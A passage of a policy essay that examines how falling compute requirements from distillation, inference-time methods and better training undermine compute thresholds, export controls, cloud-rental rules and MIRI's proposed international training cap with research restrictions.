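| 6-fold (leading models, without distilled ones) | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 60-fold (high estimate of catch-up progress) | 1.1 | 2.2 |

All of these rates are uncertain. The person who made MIRI's 60-fold estimate expected a 20-fold rate for the following year. At that rate, the first fall would take a year and a half.

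The fast rates may also not hold for small runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save more compute in larger runs, so a developer whose runs stayed small would have missed much of the measured progress.

Suppose an invention cuts the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, and its advantage grows with scale as the Transformer's did over the LSTM. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP with the old method would still need 3.6 × 10^22 with the new one, a saving of a factor of about 28, not 100. The last column of the table is therefore probably too pessimistic for gains of this kind. It may be about right for gains from better data or distillation, which help small models at least as much as large ones.

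Distillation and inference-time compute weaken a threshold even without any improvement in training methods. A student model's training compute does not include the compute used to train its teacher. A model below the threshold can also do more if its user lets it reason for longer, though the benefit levelled off in the results that Ruiloba Portilla collected. A threshold also gives developers a reason to look for methods that keep them just below it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this but think the added incentive is small, since every developer already wants to get more out of its compute.

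Defenders of thresholds can reply that the most capable models will still exceed them, because the developers with the most compute use efficiency gains to build better models. This is a tendency, and GPT-5 was an exception. It also does not help a regulator who is worried about smaller developers gaining capabilities that the leading models already had.

### Export controls

A government may use export controls to deny another country a capability for good, or only to keep a lead over it. Efficiency gains defeat the first aim. If a control caps the size of the largest training run a country can manage, and the compute needed for each capability keeps falling, everything that others have already built will eventually fit under the cap. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an example from image recognition. Training a program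 to classify the pictures in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both methods and chips had improved.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models efficiency gains as available to every developer, but concedes that a leading company may have some to itself, because the methods are secret or suit only its own models and hardware. Smaller developers would then catch up more slowly, but they would still catch up in the long run as long as some improvements become common knowledge.

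A lead can survive because the leader uses the better methods too and keeps improving its models while followers catch up. Faster progress does shorten the lead in calendar time. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about two years to match the leader's present models if its methods improve threefold a year, and just over one year if its stock of chips also triples annually.

Some efficiency gains help followers more than leaders. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, notes that progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it extends what the best models can do, as with distillation. Distillation therefore threatens a lead more than better training methods do. Inference-time methods tend to strengthen export controls, since a country that relies on them needs more chips.

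A lead is also worth less where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues point out that programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A developer therefore gains almost nothing from using more compute on that task. But in direct competition, such as financial trading, even a small advantage can bring a large reward. An export control can thus help preserve a military advantage despite rising efficiency, though it cannot ensure that a country never gets a capability others have already built, such as AI that finds flaws in software.

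### Rented computing

Rules on remote computing are meant to stop developers from renting the chips that export controls prevent them from buying. They depend on data-centre operators noticing large customers, which gets harder as training runs shrink. The American rule of November 2026 sets its limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At the speed of V3's training run, that many chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in about 45 days. Once a capability that used to take 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^24, a company could train a model with that capability without exceeding the limit.

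A run of that size still leaves records. It uses about 800,000 chip-hours, which cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour, and the cloud company has to bill a customer for them. Ansari notes that cloud companies already record chip-hours, types of chip, network connections and power use for billing and fraud detection. Classification programs have used such data to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

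Electricity use reveals less about small training runs. Training BLOOM, an open language model, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, a two-thousandth of what the Colossus supercomputer needs. An observer cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data. This would help only if the companies shared their totals or the customer stayed with one of them.

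Extending oversight to smaller runs also makes it more intrusive. Sastry and colleagues favoured identity checks for foreign customers who rent enough compute for a 10^26 FLOP run. They argued that the burden would be light because such a run would cost at least $100 million, far more than a start-up or university laboratory could afford. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would affect customers who spend one or two million dollars, including many ordinary businesses.

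These rules don't cover a customer who collects a stronger model's answers for distillation, because that customer rents no chips. For training, they remain useful against the largest runs, which still need thousands of connected chips in one place. Billing records could also help investigators who already suspect a particular customer.

### An international cap

An international cap would bind every country, so it isn't meant to preserve anyone's lead. It fails if any developer can reach the forbidden capability with less compute than the cap allows. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a detailed version on behalf of MIRI. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every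 intellectual task, until someone can build it safely. They think this could take decades.

The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, but nobody could add more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training to them.

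Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. They chose this threshold partly because 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Leaving small groups of chips unmonitored is acceptable in large part because of that two-year wait. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year for two years, the same chips could do the equivalent of the two-year job in 81 days. If it improved 20-fold a year, they would need less than two days.

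Other proposals have the same weakness. *Taking control* (2023) recommended an initial moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, with an exception for one secure international laboratory. At the threefold rate, a run of that size in November 2025 could achieve what would have taken almost 10^25 FLOP when the proposal appeared two years earlier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another plan under which only a joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP.

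Distillation could also take place below MIRI's limits. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's answers, the distillation step took less than 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which would need no approval under the agreement. This matters less to Scher and colleagues than it would to a government worried about present-day misuse, because copying an existing model does not in itself bring anyone closer to superintelligence. They propose restricting research as well as compute because new methods do bring it closer.

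### Restricting research

The agreement would restrict work on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international office would decide which projects to ban and which to monitor. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted work. Inspectors would interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Inspectors would also check that developers used only known methods in approved training runs.

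Scher and colleagues give three reasons for going this far. First, the usual threefold yearly efficiency gain would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those computers even if it were possible. Second, a single invention could bring a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone brought a 7.2-fold gain, or about two years of progress, and scaling experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a much larger gain for large training runs. Third, someone might find an approach outside present-day machine learning that needs far less compute.

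A compute cap that doesn't also limit research might even encourage discoveries that would make the cap ineffective. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lasting limit on compute could lead developers to make ever better use of small training runs. An international cap would give all developers this incentive, which export controls give only to some.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) lists 15 developments that could end governments' ability to adopt such a plan and rates how hard each would be to reverse. A country that refuses inspections could later accept them, and governments could recover scattered chips, though with difficulty. Barnett, who co-wrote the agreement, classes continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse, along with the release of dangerous models. Governments cannot make a method secret again once it is widely known.

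Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible if algorithmic progress continues long enough, for example once someone can train a catastrophically dangerous model on one consumer graphics chip. In the table above, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need only a single H100 after about eight years at the threefold rate, or about two at the 60-fold rate. These estimates assume that the rates hold for very small runs, which is doubtful. They also apply only to capabilities that today's largest runs can produce, and nobody knows whether those include the ones Barnett fears. He accepts that governments may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it, so he recommends acting early. A sceptic could answer that the same uncertainty makes early action hard to justify.

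Past progress is nearly irreversible, but governments could still slow future progress. Barnett thinks they would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. His 2025 study of past innovations similarly found that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research controversial and normally a bad idea. One difficulty is deciding what to restrict. A better optimiser for a medical model may work equally well for a general one. If better data explains most of the progress, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests it might, the ban would also have to cover people who select and clean text, a far larger group than those who invent new kinds of network. The agreement would give inspectors access to the data used in monitored runs, but not to the data used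 in smaller ones.

The historical precedents are mixed. Scher and colleagues cite a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and export rules that restricted encryption until 1996. The courts have never settled whether the nuclear law is constitutional when private citizens produce the information. Encryption is an awkward example because the government failed to keep the RSA method from becoming public. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials that inspectors can look for, while anyone with a computer and a description of a training method can use it.

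Verification may be the hardest problem. Barnett notes that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that a state could refuse inspectors access to classified laboratories. The state would then be unable to prove that it had no secret programme, even if it had none. It helps that there are few leading researchers, because it would attract attention if they disappeared into such a programme. This would help less if AI systems learned to do the research themselves, since nobody can question every copy of a model about its work.

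Research limits would also give governments a great deal of power. Sastry and colleagues warn that central control over computing can entrench inequality and help a state suppress dissent. Monitoring what scientists study would go further. Scher and colleagues answer that without an agreement, superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in existence. This is a good answer only for people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because anyone who thinks it distant or impossible would see much smaller benefits from the agreement in return for the same surveillance.

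### Every dangerous system or only the strongest

These disputes stem from a disagreement about what oversight has to achieve. Efficiency gains will eventually defeat oversight that must catch every system with a given capability, but oversight that only has to cover the most capable systems of the day can last much longer. Sastry and colleagues call this the question of absolute and relative capability, and they think it largely determines how much algorithmic progress undermines compute governance. They expect a small number of developers to keep building the most capable models as long as larger training runs remain worthwhile, and governments can regulate those developers through their compute.

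The main argument for concentrating on the strongest systems, made by Pilz and colleagues, is that new dangers will probably appear first in models from the developers with the most compute. Other developers will reach the same capabilities later, which gives governments time to prepare. If the leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower can use only 10^24, the gap lasts about one year if algorithmic efficiency improves 60-fold a year, and about four years if it improves threefold. In that time, the leader's model could help companies find and repair flaws in important software before weaker models can exploit them.

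Using a lead in AI capability for defence works better against some dangers than others. Defenders can repair software within weeks or months if they act promptly. But Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, so a stronger model might not protect anyone against a pathogen designed with a weaker one. Society would then be only as safe as the least careful group with access to the capability, and a lead of a few years would only delay the problem.

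Publishing a model's weights can also reduce the time for preparation to almost nothing, because others no longer need to train the model. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Users can also make a published model more capable. Jin and colleagues found that the best modified versions of open models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases of the same size, and that small models improved the most.

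Scher and colleagues take the absolute view because they believe that one misaligned superintelligence, built anywhere, could end human life, leaving no later period in which to prepare. Their plan and the relative view both focus first on the developers with the largest training runs, who are the most likely to build such a system first, but they differ over whether governments may let everyone else catch up. Barnett adds that once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control the far smaller clusters that can run it, so he wants them to act before anyone trains it.

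The effect of efficiency gains on compute governance depends on the risk. Compute governance remains reasonably well suited to risks that arise only at the frontier, or that defenders can deal with in a few years, but it gradually becomes unsuitable for risks that start at a fixed level of capability and have no good defence.

### When laboratories short of chips publish their methods

Efficient methods developed under export controls can spread to everyone else. Archimedes, the forum writer who suggested that the controls speed up AI worldwide, thought that Google and OpenAI benefited far more from DeepSeek's publications than from Meta's. If so, the controls help create methods that reduce how much compute developers need.

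Jin and colleagues provide some evidence that Chinese developers became more open under pressure. Developers on GitHub can copy a public project to work on it. Around major American policy announcements, copying of language-model projects associated with China rose by an average of 0.143 copies per project each week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. Researchers at American companies also mention Chinese open models in their papers, but American patents hardly ever do.

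The figures show an association but cannot establish that the controls caused the change. The Chinese government had promoted open collaboration since at least 2015, and publishing models also helps companies win users abroad. An American paper's use of a Chinese model also doesn't show that anyone has adopted the method behind it. Some laboratories would have published their work even without a chip shortage, so critics can count against the controls only the additional discoveries that the shortage produced.

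Even a real increase might be modest. If these discoveries raised the whole field's yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 3.3-fold, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed for a capability would take 3.9 years instead of 4.2. If export controls instead reduced how much Chinese laboratories discovered in total, which seems more likely if the cut in compute is large, the fall would take slightly longer than 4.2 years.

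Publishing an efficiency method affects export controls differently from compute thresholds and caps. A published method helps the companies with the most chips at least as much as the laboratory that discovered it, so the United States could keep its lead. But it also lets more developers reach a given capability while staying below a threshold or cap. A government that uses export controls only to stay ahead can accept this, but if it also wants to limit who can build dangerous models, publication partly undermines that aim.

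### Duties based on capability or company

Since compute is becoming a less reliable sign of danger, many supporters of compute governance want to combine it with other rules, such as duties based on what a model can do. Pilz and colleagues propose that governments require developers of large models to test them for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Such tests can reveal dangerous capabilities in a distilled model that took little compute to train, and they can account for the effects of long reasoning if the testers give the model enough time.

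But someone has to know that the model exists and choose the right tests. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that nobody can yet translate scores reliably into a level of risk. Training compute therefore remains useful for deciding which models to test first, even if it predicts the results less well.

Duties could also apply to companies rather than to individual models. Pilz and colleagues want governments to oversee the largest users of compute, including how they deploy their models. This approach could cover a company like OpenAI even when it trains a better model with less compute than its last. It could also cover research and models that a company uses only internally. Barnett suggests that developers report their models' capabilities, their chip stocks and any incidents. He also proposes protection for whistleblowers and, as a further option, permanent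 inspectors like those at American nuclear power plants.

Duties placed on companies work best while the dangerous models come from a few large firms. They would miss a small group that distilled a model from published weights, and so would a capability test, unless the group came forward. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments build defences before the capability spreads, and intervene directly in the spread of the few capabilities that no defence can handle.
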